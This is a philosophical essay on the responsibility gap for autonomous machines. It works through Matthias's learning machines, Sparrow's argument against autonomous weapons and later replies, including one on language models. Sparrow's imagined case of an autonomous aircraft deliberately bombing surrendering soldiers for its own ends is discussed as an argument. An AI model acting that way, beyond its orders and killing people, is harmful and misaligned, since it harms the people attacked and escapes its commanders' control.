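# The principle of human responsibility as a constraint on autonomous machines, and its limits after deployment

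## What the principle of human responsibility says and what it forbids

The principle of human responsibility is the view that someone must be answerable for every significant decision, and that only a human being can be. Philosophers, lawyers and diplomats appeal to it when they discuss autonomous systems, which are machines that, once switched on, choose among actions without a human approving each one. Examples include weapons that pick their own targets and driverless cars. Many people infer from the principle that nobody should let such machines make life-and-death decisions.

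The principle rests on the idea that when a decision leads to someone's death, the family should be able to find the person who made it, ask for the reasons, and blame that person if the reasons were bad. Nobody can do this with a machine. An engineer may be able to print a log of what it did, but a log does not replace an apology, and punishing a machine achieves nothing. If the machine decides, the family may have nobody to question or blame, and the simplest way to prevent that is to keep the machine away from the decision.

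This runs several claims together. Separated, they form an argument in four steps:

1. For each decision that puts lives at stake, someone must be justly responsible.
2. Only humans can be responsible.
3. For the decisions of a sufficiently autonomous machine, no human is responsible.
4. So nobody may deploy such a machine for decisions that put lives at stake.

Steps 1 and 2 are the principle itself. Step 4, the deployment constraint, is a rule of conduct that follows from them only when step 3 is added.

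### Why the first two steps forbid nothing

Together, the two halves of the principle require some human to be responsible for each life-and-death decision. This doesn't by itself rule out using any existing machine, because a human may well be responsible for what a machine does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), the paper that named the problem, gives the example of a candle. If the owner uses it properly and burns down the house, the owner is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The principle gives no reason to ban candles, since a human is responsible in either case.

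The same combination appears in recent work on AI. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) defends a strong version of step 2, on which systems that work by optimisation cannot bear responsibility at all, but rejects step 3. It gives people more duties and does not ban the machine. Designers answer for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use it, and operators for checking its output. On this view, AI concentrates human responsibility, and the supposed gap is "a mirage".

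Step 2 is the less disputed half of the principle, at least for present machines. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), argue that blaming or punishing something makes sense only if the reaction can affect it, physically or mentally, and that today's machines lack this capacity. The capacity is not sufficient for responsibility, because dogs feel pain and pleasure but nobody holds a dog responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. Lauwaert and Oimann do not rule out that machines might one day qualify as responsible.

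The remaining step, step 3, needs careful wording. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons, separates easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case, such as an engineer deliberately programming a weapon to attack civilians, the engineer is responsible, however autonomous the weapon is. In a hard case, the weapon causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. Step 3 is plausible only for hard cases. Nobody knows in advance which kind of case a given machine will produce, so the ban in step 4 rests on the risk of a hard case. A defender of the ban has to say how much of that risk is too much.

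### The conditions of responsibility, and a dog that bites

Step 3 usually rests on two conditions that most theories place on responsibility. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, defines both. The control condition concerns the power a person needs over an outcome to be responsible for it. The knowledge condition, also called the epistemic condition, concerns what the person knew or could reasonably have been expected to know.

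The second half of the knowledge condition matters because ignorance is not always an excuse. A driver who runs a red light is responsible for the crash even if she had never heard of the rule, since drivers have a duty to know it. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act that culpably damages one's own knowledge a "benighting act". *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) applies her term to hospitals that install diagnostic systems whose workings no one can inspect. These hospitals give up some insight into their diagnoses and likely errors, but refusing the systems would leave them with the errors and biases of unaided doctors, so it is hard to say which choice is culpable.

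"Responsible" also has more than one meaning. Suppose a dog with no history of aggression gets out because a gate latch breaks, and bites a postman.

The owner is answerable, meaning that the postman can fairly expect her to explain what happened and what she will do about it. The broken latch does not excuse her from explaining. She is not blameworthy, because she neither knew nor should have known that the latch would fail. She would be blameworthy if the dog had bitten two people before and she had left the gate open. She may also be liable, meaning that she has a legal duty to pay or to bear a penalty. Liability does not require moral fault, and in many places a dog's owner must pay for the injury even if she took every reasonable care. The dog caused the bite, but it is not answerable, blameworthy or liable.

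What step 1 demands depends on the meaning of "responsible". If liability is enough, a parliament can satisfy step 1 with a statute that names who pays, and step 3 becomes false once the statute takes effect. If step 1 demands a blameworthy person, it seems much too strong, since patients die in operations where everyone took proper care, and few people would conclude that surgery must stop. Answerability is the most plausible reading, but the dog's owner was answerable without having any control over the latch. A lack of control may therefore show that nobody is to blame, but it does not as easily show that nobody is answerable. The four steps support a ban only if "responsible" means the same thing in all of them.

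### Matthias on machines that learn

In ordinary practice, Matthias says, a manufacturer specifies in the manual what a machine will do, and so passes control to the operator. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Sometimes neither has enough control. For example, a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, but the signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says that in such a case nobody is responsible, and society shares the cost through taxes and insurance.

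In Matthias's next version of the example, the vehicle can learn. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this data to choose its own route. It falls into a hole again, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and free of mistakes, and that the choice of route depended on data the vehicle collected after it landed. Matthias gives similar examples of a learning elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense, and a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child.

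In his account, the knowledge condition fails because of how such machines store what they learn. A programmer can read and correct the instructions in a conventional program, but a neural network stores what it has learned as a large matrix of numerical weights. Engineers can test the network, but they cannot look up what it has learned or, worse, what it has failed to learn.

The control condition fails because some machines keep learning while in use. In reinforcement learning, a machine improves by trial and error and must try some bad actions to find better ones. A designer who wants it to adapt must therefore allow errors rather than remove them. Supervision may not help either, since no person can follow in real time what a program does with sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building. Matthias writes that the programmer turns from a coder into a "creator of software organisms". He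 uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it.

Matthias did not go on to step 4. He thought giving up such machines was "not a realistic option", and he called on moralists and legislators to deal with the gap instead. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow turned the same reasoning into an argument against deploying autonomous weapons.

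One of Matthias's own examples fits his account badly. A program looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, and everyone knows this beforehand. False alarms are a predictable kind of error, and a chemical test with the same error rate would raise the same question of responsibility even though it doesn't learn. The programmer is excused here because the risk was worth taking, not because of ignorance or lack of control.

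### Whether choosing the machine is control enough

Matthias considers the reply that engineers can at least predict errors statistically, but dismisses it in a footnote because knowing how often elevators perform well does not guarantee against the next error. Most of his critics disagree with him on this point. They argue that someone who foresees a kind of accident and goes ahead anyway is responsible for the harm, even without foreseeing the particular accident.

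Lauwaert and Oimann argue for this with the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel, and badly injures a cyclist. She had no control at the moment of the crash and could not have known that a seizure would come just then. She is still responsible, because she knew the risk and chose to drive. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, and the owner of a self-driving car knows that it may hit someone, so Lauwaert and Oimann hold them responsible too. They accept that a responsibility gap can remain when nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and argues that harms caused by AI produce an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

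The comparison with the driver proves less than it seems to, because she should not have been driving. A hospital that installs a diagnostic program because it misses fewer cancers than the doctors did has done nothing wrong, even though the program will miss some. *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022), an essay on an Oxford ethics blog, makes the general point that deciding to risk a bad outcome, if the decision is justified and neither negligent nor reckless, may not be enough for genuine moral responsibility. Foreseeing the risk makes a reckless deployer blameworthy but a careful one answerable at most. So if step 3 concerns blame, it is most plausible for the machines that people have the best reasons to use, which is a difficulty for an argument that bans those machines first.

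Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, raise a different objection. They call the two conditions a "red herring" because findings in cognitive science suggest that people also often lack insight into what they are doing and firm control over it. If step 3 depends on very strict versions of the conditions, many decisions by human soldiers and drivers will fail them as well. If the versions are looser, some human behind the machine will probably meet them.

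### Four kinds of gap

So far, a responsibility gap has meant that nobody can be blamed. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think that this is too narrow, and that learning machines are only one cause of such gaps. Large organisations caused harms with no clear culprit long before neural networks existed.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the familiar problem the culpability gap. An automated car may involve a driver, a car maker, two software firms, data from other drivers, a standards body and a licensing agency. Even when the system as a whole could have avoided a crash, it may be that no individual in it could have predicted or prevented the crash, and then each has a legitimate excuse. They worry that when such excuses become routine, people have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the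 public may look for a scapegoat.

The moral accountability gap arises when one person cannot explain a decision to another. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is right. The public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. Secrecy and outsourcing can contribute to this gap as much as opaque software does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's reports of private contractors who could not or would not say why the systems they ran for American states had misallocated welfare benefits.

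The active responsibility gap concerns the duty to prevent future harm. It exists when the people who design or use a system do not see this duty, or lack the ability or the will to carry it out. One example is a soldier who knows that he must use a new weapon lawfully but has had too little training to do so, or cannot resist pressure from his superiors. This gap can exist before anyone is harmed, and an army can close it with training.

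In terms of the dog example, the culpability gap is a lack of anyone blameworthy, and the two accountability gaps are failures of answerability. This distinction helps with step 3 because the gaps have different remedies. For that reason, Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that they belong under one heading. A rule that makes software explainable may give citizens their explanation without narrowing the culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already argued that the gaps contribute to one another, and they propose addressing the gaps together by designing for meaningful human control, which is roughly control good enough for a human to remain responsible.

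### Whether "responsibility gap" is one idea

Scholars have gone from disagreeing about which cases count as responsibility gaps to disagreeing about what the term means. On March 6, 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium, and nearly 200 people died. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Da Silva quotes, considers this a leading example of a responsibility gap because the company was extremely sloppy but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault. Lauwaert and Oimann use the same case to show what a responsibility gap is not. They say several people were responsible, including the crewman who slept while the doors stood open, and the only difficulty was working out how much each had contributed.

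In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) concludes that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes two replacements. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment is a faulty distribution of control, which can be a problem whether or not anyone is to blame. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) had earlier denied that responsibility gaps exist. They argued that either a harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is acceptable.

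If Veluwenkamp is right, step 3 is mistaken as it stands. Where the gap is epistemic, some human is responsible, and investigators need good records to find out who more than they need a ban. Where control is misaligned, the remedy is to redistribute it, and refusing to deploy is just one way to do that. A defender of the four steps can answer that the hard cases remain, because even a perfect investigation might show that everyone acted well. Veluwenkamp's scheme allows for that result, but under it the harm would be blameless and there would be no gap.

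Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), locate the trouble further back and describe much of the debate as "old wine in new bottles". The old question is whether people hold someone responsible because that person is responsible, or whether being responsible consists in others' fittingly reacting with resentment, gratitude and the like. The second view goes back to Peter Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" of 1962. Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by their answer:

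| Which comes first | There is a gap | There is no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Being responsible | Sparrow, Roff | Danaher, Kraaijeveld, Himmelreich |
| Holding responsible | nobody | Tigard, Coeckelbergh |

The cell may be empty because step 3 appears to presuppose that responsibility is a fact about a person's capacities, such as control, and that others can be wrong about this fact. Someone who starts from the practice of holding people responsible tends to see a new machine as a reason to adjust the practice. The pattern is suggestive at best, because seven authors are a small sample and Oimann and Tollon classified them by the words they used. But it would explain why the two sides rarely answer each other. Himmelreich, who shares Sparrow's starting point, can dispute step 3 directly by saying that a commander without control over a weapon's particular act still controls the risk of it. Tigard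 cannot argue that way, because he does not think that control determines whether someone is responsible.

The dispute continues. *Agency and Architectural Limits* called the gap a mirage, and two months later *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) drew on the same literature to present an impossibility theorem about governing groups of humans and AI agents.

### What changes once the machine is in use

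Step 1 is a demand that can always be met before deployment. If no human could justly be responsible for a machine's decisions, a government or a company can leave the machine switched off. The losses may be great, and may even include lives, but nobody has to give up any part of the principle.

This solution is no longer available once someone has died. Step 4 may still be a reason to switch the machine off before it kills again, but it gives no guidance about the death that has already happened. Someone should be responsible for the decision that led to the death, but only a human could be, and no human is. If all three statements are true, the demand in step 1 has not been met and cannot be met later.

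One response is to hold no one responsible for the harm, but to keep step 1 as a standard, admit that the deployment violated it, and perhaps pay the family from a common fund, as Matthias's society pays for the lost vehicle on Mars.

Another option is to find a responsible human after all, which means rejecting step 3. Gong (2025) argues that responsibility should go primarily to those who voluntarily took the step that put the situation out of control and who expected to benefit personally from it, and that every supposed gap contains at least one such person. That may well be true, but the person may still not deserve blame, and people most want to find someone responsible when the search is least likely to be fair.

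One can also give up step 1. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They would accept the same of machines if the risk, both overall and to each person, is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while lawyers are still arguing about what it means for AI. Lauwaert and Oimann add that people can get much of what they want from blame without it, since a technician can correct the fault so that it does not recur and a funeral can honour the dead. These might not satisfy the family in the opening example.

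The last possibility is to give up step 2 and blame the machine. Few philosophers defend this, but psychologists have repeatedly found that ordinary people are willing to blame robots. Oimann and Tollon observe that this finding is most awkward for those who think responsibility rests on the practice of holding one another responsible.

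## Sparrow's surrendering soldiers and the argument against deployment

In the early 2000s the United States Army was working on what the press called a "robot army" and hoped to have it ready by 2012. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked whether an army could ethically send such machines into battle, and he based his answer on an imagined case.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who pose no threat, have put down their weapons and have made it clear that they want to surrender. He stipulates that nothing malfunctioned: the orders were clear, and the aircraft knew who the soldiers were and what would happen to them. It also had its own reasons for the attack. It might have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it might have meant to frighten other enemy troops, test its weapons,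 or avenge robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the aircraft had no human pilot.

The case does not depend on the talk of revenge that makes it sound far-fetched. Sparrow explains in a note that the aircraft need not represent its reasons in this form. Its designers might give it goals such as keeping its own side strong, lowering enemy morale and gathering data on new bombs. Weighing these goals could favour killing the prisoners, and an observer would naturally attribute a motive to the aircraft.

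### Why someone must be responsible for each death

Sparrow's premise is step 1 applied to war. He holds that a side can fight justly only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. He treats this requirement as part of *jus in bello*, the branch of just war theory that governs conduct during a war, and gives two reasons for it.

The first is respect for the enemy. Anyone who kills an enemy soldier owes him at least the assurance that somebody accepts responsibility for the decision to take his life, or could be made to accept it. An army that does not ensure this treats its enemies "like vermin". The dead soldier's relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.

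The second ground is that nobody can prosecute a war crime without identifying the person behind it, and Sparrow expects armies to fight much worse wars as a result. The rule against attacking civilians also presupposes a person who can obey or break it.

Sparrow doesn't separate these grounds, but they have different requirements. Respect seems to require someone answerable, who can face the relatives and explain, while prosecution requires someone blameworthy, whom a court may fairly punish. Sparrow's wording of the first ground would even let an officer volunteer to be answerable, and other philosophers later developed this idea into a proposal for accepting responsibility in advance.

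Sparrow condemns a means of war only if its nature typically leaves no one responsible for the deaths it causes. Anti-personnel mines are one of his examples, since nobody who lays a mine decides who will step on it. Accidental deaths for which no one is responsible happen in all wars, and he calls them regrettable but inevitable failures to live up to the principle.

The premise covers lawful killings as well as massacres. If an autonomous aircraft chooses its own targets and no human is responsible for its choices, then no human is responsible when it kills armed enemies in ordinary combat. The aircraft would therefore fail this test even though it would presumably massacre prisoners very rarely. The problem would exist without the surrendering soldiers, though their case makes it vivid.

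Weapons of mass destruction, another of Sparrow's examples, are a harder case for his argument. He concedes in a note that people do hold whoever orders such an attack responsible for all the deaths, because they can expect that person to know that civilians will probably die and there is no other plausible culprit. He suggests that both reasons may fail for an autonomous weapon. But an officer who has read Sparrow's article knows that such a weapon may attack the wrong people, so it is hard to see how ignorance could excuse the officer.

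Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, also questions whether such gaps are wrong at all. He defines a responsibility gap by three conditions: something that can decide and act, but cannot be responsible, does a thing; no one is responsible for it; and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. He notes that the acts of animals also fit this definition, although few people see a moral scandal there. He still grants Sparrow's premise for the sake of argument, as most of Sparrow's critics do.

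### Three candidates for the dock

The manager of the Army's programme told Sparrow by email that a person would approve every shot. Sparrow agrees that this would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but doubts that it would last. Air combat is becoming too fast for people to make the decisions, and an enemy can jam the radio link between a weapon and its supervisor. Once one country removes the supervisor, its rivals have a strong reason to do the same. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a display in which software has already marked each approaching aircraft as friend or foe.

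Suppose that no human approved the bombing. Sparrow first considers whether the programmers are responsible. A court could fairly convict them if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk by using it. Sparrow relies more on Matthias's point about machines that learn. Once such a machine is autonomous, Sparrow says, blaming its programmers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The warning would transfer responsibility to the army, so only the appeal to autonomy could leave no one responsible.

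The commanding officer who sent the aircraft looks like a better choice to hold responsible. Armies already hold officers responsible for the people killed by long-range artillery, because an officer who gives the order to fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. Sparrow concedes that the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007 were like artillery in this respect and raised no new problem of responsibility.

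Sparrow denies that the analogy extends to more advanced machines. If autonomy were just another kind of scatter, more autonomous weapons would be less accurate, yet armies want them because they expect them to pick out the right targets more reliably. Sparrow instead holds that an officer's orders influence what an autonomous machine does without determining it. The machine could attack someone else, in a sense of "could" that he admits is "somewhat mysterious", since explaining it would require a theory of free will. He argues that the more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it is to punish the officer, and that if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer is not responsible for the deaths.

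The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that to be responsible is to be a proper object of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment. Possible punishments for a machine include docking its wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. These measures might satisfy a wish for revenge, but he argues that they count as punishment only if the machine suffers in a way that people find morally compelling. Hearing that the machine's gears are short of oil, or that it can no longer play chess online, would not console a grieving relative. The suffering must be real enough that, if the machine turned out to be innocent, people would feel they had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. No machine of 2007 came close to suffering in this way, and Sparrow believes that none ever will, though he does not try to prove it.

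### The comparison with child soldiers

Sparrow has now described a machine that is too autonomous for its commander to be responsible for what it does, but not autonomous enough to be responsible itself. He uses child soldiers to show that this combination is possible. Children make decisions and carry out plans, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. But they do not understand the moral weight of killing, or why anyone would punish them for it, so they are not responsible for what they do. When child armies fought in Angola and Liberia, he writes, civilians died without anyone being responsible for their deaths.

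The problem with sending a child to kill is that the child might do something else, not that children are unreliable. Sparrow remarks that a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height.

He therefore pictures a scale. At the bottom are things with little or no autonomy, such as shells, and whoever uses them is responsible for the results. At the top are full moral agents, who are responsible for themselves. In between is a range with vague borders, where neither the person who set an action in motion nor the thing that carried it out is responsible for it. Sparrow says that people usually pretend everything in this range belongs at the top or the bottom. He expects advanced weapons to become autonomous enough to enter the range, but finds it difficult to imagine them becoming full moral agents.

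An army could still decide to hold the commanding officer responsible for everything the weapon does. Sparrow answers that the army would then sometimes punish officers for acts they could not control. Deploying such a weapon is therefore unfair either to the people it may kill or to the officer who takes the blame. A law that names the officer only determines which of them is treated unfairly, so it does not refute this argument.

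The comparison with children can be used against Sparrow. A commander who sends ten-year-olds into a village with rifles cannot excuse himself by saying that children are hard to control. Most people would blame him for the deaths because he should never have sent them. If Sparrow is right that no one should deploy the aircraft, then an officer who knowingly deploys it is at fault in the same way. Sparrow wants the ban because no one would be responsible for the bombing, but the ban would make this officer responsible. Sparrow can reply that the officer is to blame for the deployment and not for the bombing, and that the families are owed an answer about the bombing. His argument depends on that distinction, and the dispute about the commander is largely about how much it matters.

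### Whether the commander lacks control

Himmelreich helpfully sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The commander does not control whether the weapon bombs these particular people.
2. A person is responsible only for what he or she controls.
3. The commander is responsible for the bombing of these particular people.

Sparrow and Himmelreich accept claims 1 and 2 and reject claim 3. But Himmelreich thinks the commander controls something else, and that this control is enough to make her responsible.

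Himmelreich defines control strictly. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that the outcome would occur in every relevantly similar situation in which she gave it, and in none in which she did not. If she orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time and it does, she controlled that outcome, although she did not drop the bomb herself. If she instead orders the weapon to patrol a large region out of radio contact and attack legitimate targets, and it destroys one, she did not control the destruction of that target, because in a similar situation the weapon might have picked another target or none. She did control whether there was a weapon in the region that might bomb something. He calls this a "probabilistic outcome" and says that she can be responsible for bringing it about, as people often are for taking risks.

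Two examples support him. In one, a killer has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. He doesn't control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. In the other, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the dangers, and the climber and a ranger die. She did not want this outcome and may have made the right decision, but people can still ask her to justify it.

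In Himmelreich's example, a drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets, whereas Sparrow's aircraft attacks them deliberately. He argues that this difference does not affect the commander's control, since a weapon's bad intentions are another way for a mission to go wrong, and she takes that risk too. She also cannot easily plead ignorance, because armies test new weapons and tell commanders how often they fail, and everyone knows that no soldier or machine is perfect at distinguishing legitimate targets from illegitimate ones.

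The strict definition gives the commander less control than it first appears to. In the patrol case, the outcome she controls is that the weapon goes out and bombs some targets or none. This is true whenever the weapon goes out, so controlling that outcome just means controlling the deployment. This looks like a lot of control in the example of the killer with the random machine because every possible result is a murder. The mountain rescue is much closer to a careful officer's situation, and Himmelreich does not say that the commander in that example is blameworthy.

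Sparrow can therefore accept the reply but question how far it satisfies his premise. If the officer took a reasonable risk, the court still has no one to punish. The relatives are better off because they can now question her, but she can explain only why she sent the aircraft. They were entitled to learn why it killed men who had surrendered, and any reasons for that were the machine's.

Sparrow can also question whether the commander could have foreseen the killing. Testers can estimate how often a weapon confuses a soldier with a civilian, but it is less clear how they would estimate the chance that it deliberately kills prisoners. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a result must be before the commander is no longer responsible for it. He also limits his claim to commanders who had a real choice about deploying the weapon. When an officer acts under orders, one has to look further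 up the chain of command for who is responsible.

Still, the reply seriously weakens Sparrow's argument, which requires that no human be responsible. Himmelreich shows that at least one human usually controls the risk and can be made to answer for it. Sparrow had already granted in a note that others may share responsibility for the circumstances in which an autonomous agent acts.

Sparrow says that when an agent acts autonomously and for its own ends, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, objects that by this standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war, because soldiers kill for the ends of a political community. Commanders have always shared responsibility for what their soldiers do. The Yamashita standard, named after a Japanese general executed for failing to stop his troops' atrocities in the Philippines, holds commanders responsible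 for what they should have known as well as what they knew.

Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq who took part with other soldiers in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and shot her parents and six-year-old sister. Green had told a combat stress team four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had said something similar to his battalion commander. Schieman thinks the officers who kept him on duty share the blame, and that an officer who deploys a morally blind machine is in a comparable position.

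The example supports blaming officers who ignore warnings, but it doesn't cover an aircraft that passed every test. Green was also tried and sentenced to life in prison, so his officers' guilt added to his own. In Sparrow's case there is no soldier to blame, so an officer's guilt would have to replace the soldier's. Schieman sees that blaming a careful commander may be unfair, and replies "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden. This reply accepts one side of Sparrow's dilemma without showing that the dilemma is false.

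Lode Lauwaert thinks Sparrow is wrong to hold claim 2, that responsibility requires control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter he wrote with Oimann, gives an example that suggests why. A scientist carrying a glass tube of poison stumbles when a fly gets in her eye, the tube breaks and several colleagues die. She could not help stumbling, and people would not normally condemn her for it. But if her job included keeping the laboratory safe, and she had failed to seal the room properly, they could fairly blame her. An officer likewise has duties that come with the job, such as finding out what a weapon cannot do before using it.

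Sparrow can answer that the scientist did control whether the room was sealed, so the example only moves control to an earlier moment. If she had sealed the room properly, she would not be to blame. Lauwaert can still conclude that an officer's lack of control over the bombing does not by itself prove that he is not responsible, so Sparrow has to show that every earlier decision was sound.

*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio 2025) disputes Claim 1. Calderonio imagines a car factory that runs without people, except that someone must press a button to start each production cycle. Normally the robots build the car as designed, and the person who pressed the button is responsible for it. In another case a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots make a substitute out of other parts and produce a car that nobody designed. Calderonio argues that the robots did not decide anything,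 because a program waits for an input and then has to run. A living thing acts even if nobody prompts it, and a person woken by an alarm can choose to stay in bed. He sees the button as a relation of control that lasts as long as the machine operates.

Calderonio then applies this to Sparrow's officer, who knew that the weapon might make mistakes and could have left it switched off. Pressing the button was the last human act of will before the deaths, so the officer remains in control and can deserve blame. He also rejects the comparison with parents, at least for the people who use a machine, because children eventually leave their parents' care, while a machine always depends on someone to start it.

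The argument sets a very low standard for control. Being able to prevent something by never starting it is different from being able to steer it, and Sparrow said the officer lacked the ability to steer. Calderonio seems to recognize the difficulty. Of the improvised car, he says that holding the person at the button entirely responsible "may be too much", since that person could neither foresee nor control what the robots did. Yet he concludes that whoever presses the button takes on full responsibility for the output. He also admits that harm which appears months or years later does not fit easily into the usual categories of intent, fault and causation.

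Sparrow can also answer that treating the weapon as a program that merely runs places it at the bottom of his scale by decree, which he had already described as a way people avoid the middle range. Calderonio does give a reason for placing it there: the machine needs an outside trigger. But a child soldier who fires only when an adult tells him to also needs one, and the adult still does not fully control where the child aims.

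### Whether a machine could be responsible

Sparrow's argument against putting the machine on trial depends on his account of punishment, which is open to question. He says in a note that punishment requires suffering if its purpose is to give offenders what they deserve, and probably also if its purpose is to deter. He concedes that it may not require suffering if its purpose is to reform offenders. A machine that engineers could correct by criticising it might then qualify for a kind of punishment without feeling anything. Answering for a decision is also different from being punished for it. The agent has to understand the decision as its own and be able to defend it or take it back, and it isn't obvious that this requires the ability to suffer.

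It is also unclear whether machines will always lack that ability. Lauwaert and Oimann, who agree that nothing can be responsible unless blame can affect it, imagine a scientist who replaces a person's nerve cells with microchips, one by one, over a month. Each chip sends the same signals as the cell it replaced. If the person still feels pain at the end, a body made partly of chips can feel pain. They offer this only as a reason not to dismiss the possibility. The example assumes that feeling survives the replacement, which is the point in dispute.

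Sparrow saw that a machine capable of bearing responsibility would defeat the purpose of using robots in war. Armies want robots so that their own soldiers do not have to die, but such a machine would itself be a soldier, and its death would matter as much as a human's.

Zárdai's *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* (2023) develops this into a dilemma. A machine without capacities very similar to those of humans cannot be responsible, and nobody should let it decide whom to kill. But if a machine does have such capacities, building it for war would be wrong.

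On his account, a responsible agent has values and can reflect on them. It can choose and revise its goals, recognise facts as moral reasons, feel empathy, and know that it has something to lose. It must also understand blame well enough to blame others. Zárdai illustrates the role of emotion with an incident in Afghanistan. Villagers sent a young child to look after livestock and see where an American patrol was. The patrol expected an ambush and could have treated the child as a combatant for passing on information, but the soldiers did not shoot. Zárdai thinks compassion probably guided them, since the rules might have allowed them to fire.

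A machine with all these capacities could suffer and be afraid. Manufacturing it solely for combat would create a slave with a miserable life. Zárdai adds that the machine might also get bored, panic or want to desert, so the army would gain little over using human soldiers.

The half of the dilemma about human-like machines is the stronger one. Human soldiers had lives before they enlisted, and most can expect to leave, so the fact that armies send humans to war too does not refute it. Zárdai sets aside the case of a machine that serves for a few years as part of a full life, and his argument would not rule it out. The half about machines unlike humans depends partly on the claim that it is unclear who would be responsible for the deaths, so it faces the same difficulties as Sparrow's argument about the commander. Zárdai also argues that such a machine would not understand the morally important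 features of its situation, which would count against deploying it even if an officer were fully responsible for the results.

Sparrow makes an exception for machines whose operators completely understand how the machines select targets and can explain this to a tribunal. Such machines could do only simple tasks, but it would be clear who was responsible for them.

By 2026 the artificial systems that seemed most like agents were language models, which can write out reasons for a decision and discuss whether it was right. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that they cannot be morally responsible. In his view, a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to what it does, which requires having thoughts that mean something to it and being able to recognise its actions as its own. A thermometer illustrates what he thinks language models lack. Its reading of 22°C is about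 the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading means that the thermometer is faulty, not that it has made a mistake.

Keshet puts language models in the same class. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and a sampling procedure then picks one, often partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. He argues that this variation is not a choice between alternatives, because randomness makes an output unpredictable without making it anyone's decision. A model may output a statement that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, and he says it cannot reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

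Some of Keshet's argument is weaker than it looks. People contradict themselves about promises too, so a model's contradictions would support his case only if the model could not resolve them when someone points them out. He also describes training as learning to predict human text, and says that sampling plays no part in it. Developers now also have models generate answers during training and reward the ones that succeed. This does not show that a model is committed to anything, but it means that the statistics of human language are not all that shapes its behaviour. His case rests mainly on the claim that a model's words mean nothing to the model itself, which philosophers of mind have disputed since long before language models existed.

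If Keshet is right, his conclusion both supports Sparrow's argument and creates a problem for it. Keshet denies that a system has beliefs and desires merely because it is useful to describe it that way, but that is how Sparrow described the aircraft's reasons for bombing the prisoners. If the aircraft had no reasons of its own, Sparrow was right that a court cannot try it. But it also becomes harder to say that the decision was the machine's and not the officer's, and Keshet himself leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Sparrow would then have to rely on the claim that the officer lacked control, against which Himmelreich's objection is most effective.

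### How many machines are in the middle range

The number of real machines this argument covers depends on what puts a machine in the middle range, and Sparrow's text suggests more than one test. Sometimes the test seems to be whether the machine selects its own targets, in which case machines in the middle range have existed for decades. Schieman describes the Captor, an American naval mine that entered service in the late 1970s and has since been retired. It lay underwater until it detected a sound like a Soviet submarine's, then launched a torpedo at the source. Sparrow's own list of weapons under development includes LOCAAS, a flying munition designed to search 33 square miles, identify vehicles and missile sites, and choose which of three warhead settings to use against them.

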